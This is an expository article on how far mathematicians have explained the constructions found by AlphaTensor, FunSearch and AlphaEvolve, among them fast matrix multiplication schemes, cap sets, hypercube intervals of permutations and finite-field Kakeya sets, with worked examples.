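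This explains the seven multiplications as one for each of the six orderings of a triangle's corners, plus one correction. It also explains the oddest product in Strassen's table, p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), which is trace(A) × trace(B). The same steps work in n dimensions, where the triangle becomes a simplex with n + 1 corners (a tetrahedron when n is 3), and they give a scheme with n³ − n + 1 multiplications.

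However, the extension needs more multiplications than earlier schemes. It takes 25 for 3 × 3 matrices, whereas Julian Laderman published a scheme with 23 in 1976, and 61 for 4 × 4 matrices, whereas using Strassen's scheme twice takes 49. Grochow and Moore say their schemes don't improve the best known counts, so an idea that fully explains one record scheme may not lead to better ones.

The triangle produces a table that looks different from Strassen's but is equivalent to it. For example, someone could double the second row of A, run Strassen's scheme, and then halve the second row of the answer. The result is correct and still takes seven multiplications, but the factor a₁₁ + a₂₂ has become a₁₁ + 2a₂₂. More generally, one can replace A with PAQ and B with Q⁻¹BR for any invertible matrices P, Q and R. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so the scheme returns P(AB)R, and a final step removes P and R.

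This is a change of basis. Two schemes are equivalent if one can be turned into the other this way or by exchanging the roles of the matrices. *On symmetries of the Strassen algorithm* (2014) restates a theorem that every seven-product scheme for 2 × 2 matrices is equivalent to Strassen's, so an explanation of one also explains the others.

Others had looked for a reason behind Strassen's algorithm before Grochow and Moore. According to *Strassen's 2x2 matrix multiplication algorithm* (2017), by Ikenmeyer and Lysikov, Clausen had already noticed that six operations, corresponding to the six ways of rearranging three objects, leave the scheme as a whole unchanged. Ikenmeyer and Lysikov's own proof starts from such symmetries and the algebra of 2 × 2 matrices, and doesn't focus on the seven explicit products. Cohn and Umans developed a more general way of building fast algorithms from groups.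 It later gave better exponents than Strassen's, but according to *Designing Strassen's algorithm*, it can't account for the seven products.

Connecting Laderman's 3 × 3 scheme to Strassen's algorithm took similarly long, 41 years. *Laderman matrix multiplication algorithm can be constructed using Strassen algorithm* (2017) starts from four transformed copies of a seven-product scheme and merges their 28 products into 19. These 19 don't multiply 3 × 3 matrices by themselves, but they are part of a construction of Laderman's 23-product scheme.

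### What AlphaTensor found

Fawzi and colleagues trained a single AlphaTensor agent on all matrix sizes up to 5 × 5. In each move, the agent chooses three lists of coefficients, typically whole numbers from −2 to 2, and most sizes of interest have more than 10¹² possible moves. The agent also played in about 100,000 random bases. Changing the basis doesn't change the number of multiplications in a scheme, so the agent only had to succeed in one basis, and a scheme with awkward coefficients in one basis may have simple ones in another.

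AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's and Laderman's schemes. Its best-known new result multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. The previous best was 49, from using Strassen's scheme twice. Cancellation is easier modulo 2 because an unwanted product disappears whenever it occurs an even number of times. With ordinary numbers, the copies would add up instead, so the scheme doesn't work there.

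In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found a scheme for multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix with 76 multiplications, where the best earlier scheme needed 80. The researchers also combined its schemes into larger ones and lowered the number of multiplications for more than 70 matrix sizes, with dimensions up to 12.

Before AlphaTensor, the only known 49-multiplication scheme for 4 × 4 matrices was Strassen's used twice. AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 others in ordinary arithmetic, no two of them equivalent. These schemes broke no record, but they are the most awkward result for anyone hoping for an explanation. For 2 × 2 matrices there is essentially one scheme to understand, whereas a person who explained one of the thousands for 4 × 4 matrices might learn nothing about the rest.

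Fawzi and colleagues also rewarded AlphaTensor for speed on particular processors, an Nvidia V100 GPU and Google's second-generation TPU. They split matrices with 8,192 rows and columns into 4 × 4 grids of blocks and timed the schemes. The winning schemes were faster than Strassen's used twice, although they took as many multiplications and more additions. The researchers' explanation is that the compiler could fuse the extra additions into other operations. This makes sense of the result afterwards, but it didn't come with a way to predict which scheme would win, and a scheme tuned for one processor did less well on the other. (AlphaEvolve's later speed-up of matrix multiplication on Google's chips came from dividing up the work differently, not from a new scheme.)

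### A rule people extracted

AlphaTensor's clearest contribution to human understanding concerns a less famous problem, multiplying a skew-symmetric matrix by a vector. In a skew-symmetric matrix, aⱼᵢ = −aᵢⱼ and the diagonal is zero. For an n × n matrix, the usual method takes n(n − 1) multiplications, one for each entry off the diagonal.

Fawzi and colleagues ran AlphaTensor on sizes 3, 4, 5 and 6. When they drew the coefficients as coloured grids, they saw a pattern that continued from one size to the next. They extended it to all n and proved the resulting method correct.

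For a matrix A and a vector b, the method can be written as follows. For each pair i < j, compute

wᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ(bⱼ − bᵢ).

For each row i, multiply bᵢ by the sum of the row:

rᵢ = bᵢ(aᵢ₁ + aᵢ₂ + … + aᵢₙ).

Entry i of the answer is then rᵢ plus all the w's that involve i.

The usual method uses each number aᵢⱼ twice, as aᵢⱼbⱼ in row i and as −aᵢⱼbᵢ in row j. The single product wᵢⱼ contains both terms, so AlphaTensor's method adds it to both rows. This also gives each row terms that don't belong there. In row i, these are all multiples of bᵢ and add up to −rᵢ, so one multiplication per row is enough to remove them.

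There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n rows, which makes n(n + 1)/2 multiplications. One of these is unnecessary. All the w's together add up to minus the sum of all the r's, so the last w follows from the others by subtraction. The final count is

n(n + 1)/2 − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 2)/2.

Take the matrix with rows (0, 2, 3), (−2, 0, 4) and (−3, −4, 0), and the vector (1, 5, 2). The pairs give w₁₂ = 2 × 4 = 8 and w₁₃ = 3 × 1 = 3. The rows add up to 5, 2 and −7, so r₁ = 5, r₂ = 10 and r₃ = −14. The r's total 1, so the w's must total −1, and w₂₃ = −1 − 8 − 3 = −12. The three entries of the answer are:

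- 5 + 8 + 3 = 16
- 10 + 8 − 12 = 6
- −14 + 3 − 12 = −23

The usual method takes six multiplications to get the same answer, while the new method takes five. For n = 100, the new method takes 5,049 instead of 9,900. Fawzi and colleagues report that earlier methods took about n² multiplications for large n, and that theirs takes about half as many and is asymptotically optimal.

This explanation does well on the four tests. It derives the method from one idea, that a single product can be used for two rows. It also extends the method from four sizes to all sizes, and predicts the exact number of multiplications for a size that nobody has searched.

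People could also understand AlphaTensor's answers for cyclic convolution, an operation that combines two lists of numbers. The researchers ran it in arithmetic modulo 17 on lists of up to eight numbers. The coefficients it found were powers of a single number, so people could explain them by recognising the discrete Fourier transform, already the standard tool for this problem.

In both of these cases, AlphaTensor had solved the same problem at several sizes, and its solutions resembled each other. Nobody has reported a similar pattern in its schemes for multiplying 3 × 3, 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 matrices, so people trying to explain the 47-multiplication scheme have only one example to work from.

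### Improving schemes without explaining them

AlphaTensor also reduced the number of multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96. Within days of its publication, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer announced a scheme with 95, which they found by transforming AlphaTensor's scheme until they could eliminate one multiplication.

*Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022) generalized the method using a small rearrangement called a flip, which applies whenever two products share a factor. Suppose a scheme computes ab for one output and ab′ for another. The flip keeps ab, replaces ab′ with a(b′ − b), and adds ab to the second output so that its value stays the same. With a = 3, b = 4 and b′ = 9, the original outputs are 12 and 27. After the flip, the products are 3 × 4 = 12 and 3 × 5 = 15, and the outputs are still 12 and 12 + 15 = 27.

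A flip doesn't reduce the number of multiplications, but it changes the factors, and after enough flips it may be possible to combine two products. For example, if two products share the factor a and go into exactly the same outputs, then ab + ab′ can be replaced with a(b + b′), which saves one multiplication. The flip graph has a point for every scheme and a line for every flip or saving. The search moves through the graph at random until it finds a saving. The version in *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication* (Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima, 2023) can also add a multiplication temporarily to get out of a dead end.

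Kauers and Moosbauer write that the flip graph offers "a new explanation for the existence of Strassen's algorithm", because a walk that starts at the usual eight-product method can reach it. This is an explanation only in a limited sense, since it shows that small, individually obvious steps lead to the scheme but not why they end at seven products. They list as an open question whether there is a systematic way to find the savings reachable from a given scheme. Without such a method, nobody can use the graph to predict where a walk will end.

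Later searches also used symmetry. The trace of ABC equals the trace of BCA and of CAB, so the three matrices can rotate roles, and some schemes are unchanged by the rotation. In such a scheme, the rotation either leaves a product unchanged or cycles it with two others, so the search has much less to track. *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes* (2025) reports that searching only for symmetric schemes reduced the number of multiplications from 97 to 93 for 5 × 5 matrices and from 160 to 153 for 6 × 6 matrices.

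People's general understanding of matrix multiplication contributed to these records. But getting from AlphaTensor's 96 multiplications to 95, and then to 93, didn't require anyone to know why the previous number was enough. Each result was another table with no stated reason why it worked.

### The 48-multiplication scheme

AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme for 4 × 4 matrices works only modulo 2. In May 2025, a numerical search program evolved by AlphaEvolve found a 48-multiplication scheme for complex matrices of the same size.

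Igor Kaporin had announced a similar scheme in November 2024, using his own numerical method. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) point out in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* that other researchers have since shown that Kaporin's scheme can't be rewritten without complex numbers.

The same three mathematicians had shown in June 2025, in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, that AlphaEvolve's scheme can be written without complex numbers. A change of basis can fill a scheme with complex numbers that it doesn't need. For example, if someone multiplies one row of A by i before running Strassen's scheme and undoes this at the end, i appears throughout the table. They asked whether AlphaEvolve's complex numbers came from such a change of basis.

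Trying changes of basis blindly on all 48 products would have been difficult, so they first looked for the scheme's symmetries. They found 32 changes of basis that only reorder the products. These symmetries divide the products into two families, one of 16 and one of 32, and generate each family from a single member. The whole scheme can therefore be rebuilt from two products and four symmetries, which generate the rest of the symmetries. They only needed a change of basis that removed the complex numbers from these six objects, and they found one. The resulting scheme works in any arithmetic that allows division by 2, which includes ordinary fractions but not arithmetic modulo 2.

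This is more than rote manipulation, because it compresses 48 products into a short description that made the rewriting possible. But it doesn't explain why the scheme works. Grochow and Moore derived the products from a symmetry, whereas Dumas and colleagues computed the symmetries from the finished products. Dumas and colleagues write of such symmetry groups that "their structural origins remain unclear", a sentence they kept in the July 2026 revision of their paper.

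Their analysis does show that AlphaEvolve's scheme isn't a minor variation on Strassen's. The coefficients of each factor form a small matrix, and its matrix rank (the number of independent rows) doesn't change under a change of basis. In Strassen's scheme, one product has factors of matrix rank 2 and the other six have factors of matrix rank 1. Using the scheme twice multiplies these ranks, which gives the first row below.

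| Scheme for 4 × 4 matrices | Products of matrix rank 4 | Rank 2 | Rank 1 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strassen's used twice | 1 | 12 | 36 | 49 |
| AlphaEvolve's | 0 | 16 | 32 | 48 |

Deleting or merging a product or two can't turn the first row into the second.

Mathematicians have also reduced the work the scheme requires beyond its main multiplications. The first version without complex numbers took 315 additions, subtractions and multiplications by constants. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, reduced this to 204. For large n, the total fell from about 10.8 × n^2.7925 operations to about 7.4 × n^2.7925. The common form of Strassen's scheme takes about 6 × n^2.8074. Based on these leading terms alone, the first version would need fewer operations than Strassen's only for matrices with more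 than about 10¹⁷ rows, while the new one would do so above about a million rows. Another version, from July 2026, reduces rounding errors instead.

Strictly speaking, these results pass the improvement test. But the researchers found them by searching equivalent forms of the scheme, partly with random walks, for tables with more zeros or simpler rows. The best choice wasn't obvious in advance, because the table with the most zeros needed 230 extra operations while one with fewer zeros needed only 204. Such a search requires knowing how changes of basis work, but not why 48 multiplications are enough.

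*Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (Agarwal, 2026) is the most detailed study of the scheme's structure so far. It builds on work by Li, Wang and Hu, who found that varying a number t in the scheme gives a family containing infinitely many schemes that aren't equivalent to each other. Agarwal checked all 4,096 cells for the entire family at once, and also found that the 48 products divide into 16 groups of three. In each group, the A factor of the rank-2 product is a simple combination of the A factors of the other two, such as their average.

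No two products in these schemes share a factor, even up to a scalar multiple, so a flip search cannot make a first move. For the member of the family with t = 2, Agarwal proved that any scheme over the complex numbers with 47 or fewer multiplications must differ from it in at least 13 of its 48 products. The proof includes a computer check of more than two billion subsets of products.

Of everything people have learned about the 48-multiplication scheme, this finding comes closest to passing the prediction test, since future searchers can use it to rule out shortening the scheme by changing 12 or fewer products. But it only covers edits to this scheme, and whether a scheme with 47 multiplications exists for ordinary numbers is still unknown.

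### Where the records stand

Dumas, Pernet and colleagues still gave 47 and 48 as the best multiplication counts for 4 × 4 matrices as of October 2026. The table compares the lowest published counts with those from before AlphaTensor.

| Matrices | Usual method | Before AlphaTensor | Lowest count | Origin of the lowest count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 3 | 27 | 23 | 23 | Laderman, 1976 |
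| 4 × 4, modulo 2 | 64 | 49 | 47 | AlphaTensor, 2022 |
| 4 × 4, with division by 2 | 64 | 49 | 48 | AlphaEvolve, 2025 |
| 5 × 5 | 125 | 98 | 93 | Symmetric flip search, 2025 |
| 6 × 6 | 216 | 160 | 153 | Symmetric flip search, 2025 |

No search has found a way to multiply 3 × 3 matrices with fewer than Laderman's 23 multiplications, and there is now a proof that none exists modulo 2. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026), which presents a large collection of 23-multiplication schemes, cites a 2026 paper for that result and a proof from October that at least 21 multiplications are necessary over every field. Proving that fewer multiplications won't work gives a different kind of understanding from deriving the scheme, and people have neither kind for 4 × 4 matrices.

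Some schemes that predate AI are also unexplained. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) lists 29 sizes with schemes that beat Strassen's growth rate. One of them multiplies a 3 × 3 matrix by a 3 × 6 matrix with 40 multiplications, and its exponent, about 2.774, is slightly lower than that of AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme. Smirnov found it by numerical optimisation years before AlphaTensor. Dumas and colleagues count its symmetries among those of unclear origin.

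People have also had much less time to explain the AI-discovered schemes. Grochow and Moore's derivation of Strassen's seven-product scheme came 47 years after the scheme itself. AlphaTensor's 47-product scheme has been public for four years and AlphaEvolve's 48-product scheme for about a year and a half, and both are far larger than Strassen's. The lack of an explanation so far is therefore weak evidence that none exists. It is better evidence that, over those four years, searches produced new schemes much faster than people derived the old ones.

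AI systems have since produced matrix multiplication results that are arguments instead of tables. In autumn 2026, an OpenAI model found a method for multiplying very large n × n matrices in which the number of multiplications grows roughly as n^2.25. By 27 October, a mathematician had written it up for other people in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026). *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts that OpenAI released a 111-page preprint on 24 November arguing that no method can have a lower exponent. A computer has checked only part of the proof. Both the method and the preprint concern growth for very large matrices, so they leave open whether 48 multiplications is the minimum for 4 × 4 matrices.

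## Combinatorial constructions from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

How well people have explained the constructions from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve depends largely on what the search was for. In the clearest case, AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that works at every size, and mathematicians explained its best program within days. When the search was for a single record-breaking object, they have usually found only a partial explanation or none. FunSearch's work on cap sets falls in between, because nobody knows why its largest cap set is so large, but a pattern in another of its programs led people to better results.

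A construction is an explicit object whose existence proves a bound. For example, a set of 512 points with some property shows that the largest such set has at least 512 points.

### Cap sets

A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three different vectors add up to zero. Addition is modulo 3, so 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. Three different vectors add up to zero exactly when their entries in each position are all the same or all different. Mathematicians say that three such vectors lie on a line.

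In dimension two there are nine vectors, and (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) form a cap set. There are four ways to choose three of them:

- (0, 0) + (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1)
- (0, 0) + (0, 1) + (1, 1) = (1, 2)
- (0, 0) + (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1)
- (0, 1) + (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 2)

None of the sums is (0, 0). Each of the other five vectors would complete a line. For example, (2, 2) lies on a line with (0, 0) and (1, 1).

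In any dimension n, the 2ⁿ vectors made only of 0s and 1s form a cap set. Larger cap sets exist, but mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to dimension six, where it is 112. In dimension eight, the largest known cap set had 496 vectors until FunSearch found one with 512.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that dimension eight has around 3¹⁶⁰⁰ possibilities, far too many to try, so they wrote a simple program that builds a cap set one vector at a time. The program gives each of the 6,561 vectors a priority, then goes through them from highest to lowest, adding each vector unless it would complete a line. FunSearch writes only the function that sets the priorities.

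The starting function gives every vector the same priority, and the program breaks ties by taking vectors in numerical order. In dimension two this produces the four vectors above, and in dimension eight it produces the 256 vectors made of 0s and 1s. FunSearch searched for priorities that lead to a larger set.

Searching for a function also had a practical advantage. The team had first tried reinforcement learning on the sets themselves, which didn't scale to large problems, according to an email from Alhussein Fawzi, one of FunSearch's developers. The computer scientist Ernest Davis quotes the email in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024).

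### Inside the 512-vector set

Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. Romera-Paredes and colleagues looked at the vectors in the order the program had added them and saw that the first 128 had no zeros, the next 256 had four nonzero entries, and the last 128 had five. An unordered list would have hidden this pattern.

There are 256 vectors without zeros, so the set contained exactly half of them. To find out which half, the researchers went back to the code. If the positions are numbered from 0 to 7, the priority depended heavily on whether the entries matched in positions 1 and 7, in 2 and 6, and in 3 and 5. They called each match a reflection. Using this idea, they wrote a new program by hand that lists the set directly, without priorities:

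| Nonzero entries | Where they may be | Reflections | Vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | Everywhere | 2 or 3 | 128 |
| 4 | 24 listed combinations of positions | 0 or 1 | 256 |
| 5 | 8 listed combinations of positions | 0 or 1, with an extra condition | 128 |

Two zeros also count as a match. The extra condition rules out equal nonzero entries in positions 1 and 7, or in 2 and 6.

Counting positions from 0, the vector (1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1) has matching entries in positions 2 and 6 and in positions 3 and 5, but not in positions 1 and 7. It belongs to the set because these matches give it two reflections. Changing the entry in position 5 to 2 leaves only one reflection, so the new vector doesn't belong.

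Some of this can be explained. All 256 vectors without zeros would form a cap set by themselves, because three nonzero entries can't all be different. Leaving out half of them allows 384 others to be added, and the rule about reflections prevents vectors of the two kinds from forming lines together.

Let u and w be two vectors without zeros, and let v be the third vector on their line. Where u and w agree, v has the same entry, and where they differ, v has a zero. Suppose v has nonzero entries in positions 0 to 3, which is one of the 24 combinations. Then u and w agree in positions 0 to 3 and differ in positions 4 to 7. Each of the three pairs has one position in each half, so exactly one of u and w has a match in each pair. With three matches split between them, one vector has at least two and the other has at most one. Only one of them is in the set, so the set never contains all three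 vectors on the line.

This explains one of the rules, but not the lists of 24 and 8 combinations or the total of 512. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that the set resembles the Hill cap, the 112-vector record in dimension six. The Hill cap also consists of half of the vectors without zeros, together with vectors whose nonzero entries occupy listed positions. They hoped the resemblance would help people find similar constructions in higher dimensions.

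Two years later, *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) reported that there was still no satisfying explanation of why the set is so large, and that there may not be one. Ellenberg is a leading expert on cap sets and worked on FunSearch, so this isn't for lack of expertise. People can read the hand-written program and use it to predict which vectors are in the set, but they can't yet derive the set's size or extend it.

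### A symmetry in the code

Mathematicians care more about how quickly the largest cap sets grow with dimension than about their size in dimension eight. If the largest cap set in dimension n has roughly Cⁿ vectors, then C is at least 2, because the 2ⁿ vectors made of 0s and 1s form a cap set. Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved in 2017 that C is at most 2.756. Any cap set also gives a lower bound on C, because people can combine copies of it to make cap sets in higher dimensions. The 512-vector set gives a bound of 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, which doesn't improve on the 2.196 from the Hill cap.

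The best lower bounds came from admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. An admissible set consists of vectors in which each entry is again 0, 1 or 2. The vectors all have the same number of nonzero entries, but no two have them in the same set of positions. Any three vectors must also have some position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and a nonzero entry. For example, (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) form an admissible set, because their first entries are 0, 1 and 2. This set is "full-size" because it uses every possible pair of positions for the nonzero entries.

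Romera-Paredes and colleagues improved the bound in five steps:

1. FunSearch found a full-size admissible set of 792 vectors with 12 entries each, 7 of them nonzero. This raised the lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184.
2. The researchers ran FunSearch again to get a more revealing program. They added a small penalty for each vector that had a high priority but didn't end up in the set. With fewer such vectors, the priorities describe the set more directly. The new program was longer, but its regularities were easier to see.
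3. They read the code and noticed that it divides the 12 positions into four groups of three: 0, 4 and 8, then 1, 5 and 9, and so on. Rotating the three entries within a group never changes a vector's priority.
4. They checked that the set itself has this symmetry. The code doesn't guarantee it, because the program skips vectors that would break the rules, and skipping some rotations but not others would have destroyed the symmetry.
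5. They changed the surrounding program so that FunSearch searched only for symmetric sets.

The last step made the search much smaller. Three entries can take 27 values, but only seven patterns remain once rotations count as the same and patterns whose own rotations break the rules are removed. With 24 entries, the number of candidates falls from about 282 billion to about 5.8 million. The smaller search led to larger sets:

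| Entries | Nonzero entries | Vectors | Lower bound on C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 7 | 792 | 2.2184 |
| 15 | 10 | 3,003 | 2.2195 |
| 21 | 15 | 43,596 | 2.2200 |
| 24 | 17 | 237,984 | 2.2202 |

About four-fifths of the improvement came after people had noticed the symmetry, and more computing alone might not have produced that gain. FunSearch failed to find the full-size set with 15 entries without the symmetry, but two of five runs found it when the symmetry was used. A conventional solver failed even at 12 entries, despite being given constraints that an earlier mathematician had worked out by hand.

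The symmetry therefore passes the extension and improvement tests, but it isn't a complete explanation, because nobody derived the sizes of the sets from it. Good admissible sets don't have to be symmetric either. Fewer than 1% of the full-size sets with 12 entries are, yet all three runs that found a full-size set found a symmetric one. A likely reason is that symmetric sets are easier to describe in a short program. If so, people could recognise the pattern partly because of how FunSearch searches.

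### Davis's objection

Davis thought the excitement about FunSearch was unwarranted. He argued that its contribution to mathematics was not unusually large and that the method suits only a narrow class of problems. He also pointed out that the language model was never told what problem it was working on.

The numbers partly support him. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the new bound as the largest improvement in 20 years, but it closed only about 0.4% of the gap between 2.2180 and 2.756. Even in dimension 1,000, it makes the guaranteed cap set only about 2.7 times as large.

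Davis also doubted that FunSearch's preference for short programs fully explains its success. A program that tries every possible set would be about as short as FunSearch's and would find the exact maximum in any dimension if it could run for long enough.

Davis was most impressed by the symmetry, which he says Ellenberg noticed. He gave Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit, but added that the discovery depended on FunSearch producing code that people can read. This is compatible with the case for explainability, though it suggests that reading the code may require one of the world's leading experts on the problem. Davis also warned that AI's contributions to mathematics had often been one-offs. That record has since improved, because Ellenberg and four other mathematicians explained a program from AlphaEvolve much more fully.

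### Large hypercubes of permutations

Williamson and his collaborators spent several days "decompiling" this program. It concerns permutations, the different ways of ordering n items. Swapping two items in a permutation counts as a step up if it increases the number of pairs that are out of order. An interval consists of all the permutations that lie between a lower one and a higher one.

Some intervals are shaped like a hypercube. In a hypercube of dimension d, each permutation corresponds to a different set of answers to d yes-or-no questions, and changing one answer moves one step up or down. A square is a hypercube of dimension two, with four corners, and a cube has dimension three, with eight. The mathematicians wanted to know how large d can be.

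Small examples are misleading. Ellenberg and colleagues report that with seven items, 93% of the intervals that are three steps high are hypercubes. Among those nine steps high the share is 0.02%, and there are none at ten steps. One might guess from this that d can't grow faster than n. The best examples that the team had found by hand had scores of 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n. (The score was a related quantity, called the d-invariant, that is quick to compute and equals the dimension when the interval is a hypercube.)

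The researchers first tried FunSearch, which cost about $10. Within half an hour, it found programs that scored close to 2n for many values of n. After adjusting one number in the code by hand, they reached 2n − 5, which was no better than before.

AlphaEvolve then ran overnight with a prompt to find a general construction. The evaluator averaged the scores for every n from 10 to 50. After several hours the scores still grew like 2n, but by morning they were growing faster than any multiple of n. The run tested 3,000 to 5,000 programs and would have cost about $70 at public prices.

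The winning program was long, and most of it did nothing useful. It contained a random search that the researchers believe almost never ran. Another part searched a large class of recursive constructions but always chose the same one. The scores were more helpful, because doubling n always doubled the score and added n. That gives 1, 4, 12 and 32 for 2, 4, 8 and 16 items, or (n/2) log₂ n in general. The mathematicians then found a simple description of what the useful part of the code did for these values of n.

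Number the positions and the items from 0 and write the numbers in binary. The lowest permutation puts in each position the item whose binary digits are those of the position in reverse. The highest permutation also reverses the digits, then changes every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0. With eight items, position 1 is 001 in binary, so the lowest permutation has item 100 there, which is 4, and the highest has item 011, which is 3:

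- Lowest: 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7
- Highest: 7, 3, 5, 1, 6, 2, 4, 0

The permutations between these two also have a simple description. A permutation can be drawn on a grid of n rows and n columns, with one dot in each column to show which item is in that position. The grid can then be divided into equal rectangles of n squares each, whose sides are powers of 2. The permutation belongs to the hypercube if, for every possible shape of rectangle, each rectangle contains exactly one dot.

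With four items, the possible rectangles are single rows, single columns and 2 × 2 quarters. Every permutation has one dot in each row and column, so only the quarters restrict the choice. Of the 24 permutations, 16 have one dot in each quarter, matching the 2⁴ vertices of a four-dimensional hypercube.

The yes-or-no questions come from rectangles twice as large, each containing two dots. The question for each rectangle is whether its dots rise or fall from left to right. Swapping the heights of the two dots reverses the answer for that rectangle and moves the permutation one step up or down. It doesn't change the answers for the other double rectangles, because each of those contains at most one of the swapped dots, and its remaining dot determines its answer. The double rectangles come in log₂ n shapes, and n/2 rectangles of each shape cover the grid, so there are (n/2) log₂ n independent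 questions. This equals the score the researchers had observed.

They also showed that the construction is within a factor of two of the best possible. A hypercube of dimension d contains 2ᵈ permutations, and there are fewer than nⁿ permutations in total, so d must be less than n log₂ n. With 1,024 items, the construction has dimension 5,120, compared with a score of 2,044 for the earlier examples and a limit of 10,240.

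This explanation does well on all four tests. It predicts the dimension for any power of 2 and derives it from one idea. It also extends to number systems other than binary, although the intervals are then no longer hypercubes. In base 3 with nine items, the condition is the sudoku rule for a single digit, which must appear once in every row, column and 3 × 3 box.

Elek (2026) also built on this work, giving a new proof in *Hypercube Richardson varieties from magic words* based on swaps between neighbours. For example, swapping the first two items of 0, 1, 2, 3, then the last two, the middle two, the first two again and the last two again gives 3, 1, 2, 0, the highest permutation in the hypercube for four items. Making only the middle swap gives 0, 2, 1, 3, the lowest, and no other selection of the five swaps gives the same result. Elek proved that when only one selection gives the lowest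 permutation, the remaining swaps are independent yes-or-no choices, so the interval must be a hypercube. Here four swaps remain, which again gives 16 permutations. Elek also reports that Gorsky, Kim and Sherman-Bennett have answered a question that Ellenberg and colleagues left open.

The mathematicians could have found the construction without AlphaEvolve. They already had the two permutations of eight items, but hadn't noticed the binary pattern. Specialists in numerical integration also knew these permutations, because the permutations spread sample points evenly over a square, but nobody had noticed that they form an interval. Ellenberg and colleagues searched AlphaEvolve's logs and found no mention of the numerical integration literature.

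They did find earlier programs that computed the right permutations when n was a power of 2. AlphaEvolve had discarded these programs because they did badly for other values of n, and only later found the same permutations again. A different way of averaging the scores would have kept the simpler programs. The choice of evaluator can therefore affect how easy the winning program is to understand, as well as how good it is.

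### Searching for an object or for a rule

Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and used it in two ways. In search mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that look for one good object, such as an arrangement of 11 shapes in a box. Each program gets a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. Several programs in turn may produce the final object, some suited to large early improvements and others to fine adjustments. This method is efficient because one call to the language model can start a search through millions of objects, but the search programs are hard for people to interpret.

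In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve has to write a program that produces a good object for any n, and the evaluator tests it on many values of n. This is harder, but a program that succeeds is more likely to contain a pattern that people can find and prove. To get interpretable programs, Georgiev and colleagues showed AlphaEvolve the best solutions only for small n, and found that less data encouraged more fundamental ideas.

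Testing programs on only one size does not favor those that work on other sizes. Ellenberg and colleagues mention a FunSearch program for choosing points on a 9 × 9 grid without creating an isosceles triangle, which does poorly on larger grids. They think it is probably no coincidence that their hypercube program was a large improvement, was easy to interpret and provably worked across sizes. All three would follow if the program was based on a real pattern. Their success may not be typical, since AlphaEvolve's improvements on well-studied problems are usually small and hard to interpret.

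### Kakeya and Nikodym sets

The finite-field Kakeya problem shows how far an explanation can go in generalizer mode. The problem concerns points with three integer coordinates from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and arithmetic is modulo p. Repeatedly adding the same step to a point produces a line of p points. A Kakeya set contains a whole line in every direction, and the aim is to find one with as few points as possible.

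For primes that are one more than a multiple of 4, Georgiev and colleagues report a set with p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. For p = 5, that is 53 points out of 125. The best earlier construction had the same two leading terms but a less precise remainder. Most of AlphaEvolve's set consists of the points (x, y, z) for which

y + x² + g + z and y + x² + g − z

are both squares modulo p, where g = (p − 1)/4. When p = 5, for example, the squares are 0, 1 and 4. About half of all numbers are squares modulo p, so the two conditions leave about a quarter of the points.

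Completing the square shows why the set contains the necessary lines. Along a line in the direction (1, b, c), the coordinates are x, s + bx and t + cx, where s and t determine where the line starts. The two expressions become

x² + (b + c)x + (s + t + g) and x² + (b − c)x + (s − t + g).

One can choose s and t so that the constant terms are ((b + c)/2)² and ((b − c)/2)². The expressions are then (x + (b + c)/2)² and (x + (b − c)/2)², which are squares for every x, so the whole line is in the set. A few extra points with x = 0 cover the remaining directions. The number g affects only how much these extra points overlap with the rest.

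AI systems produced the proof in this case. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve's program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived the formula for the size and proved it. AlphaProof, another Google system, then turned the proof into a form that a computer can check.

In the four-coordinate case, Deep Think's proof revealed a connection to elliptic curves, which explains why the remainder grows like p^1.5. The mathematicians checked this proof by hand because AlphaProof couldn't handle it and there was no exact formula to compare with computed sizes. They found that AlphaEvolve's set was very similar to one in the literature, which they hadn't given to AlphaEvolve. Outside a three-dimensional part of the space, the two sets were the same after a simple change of variables.

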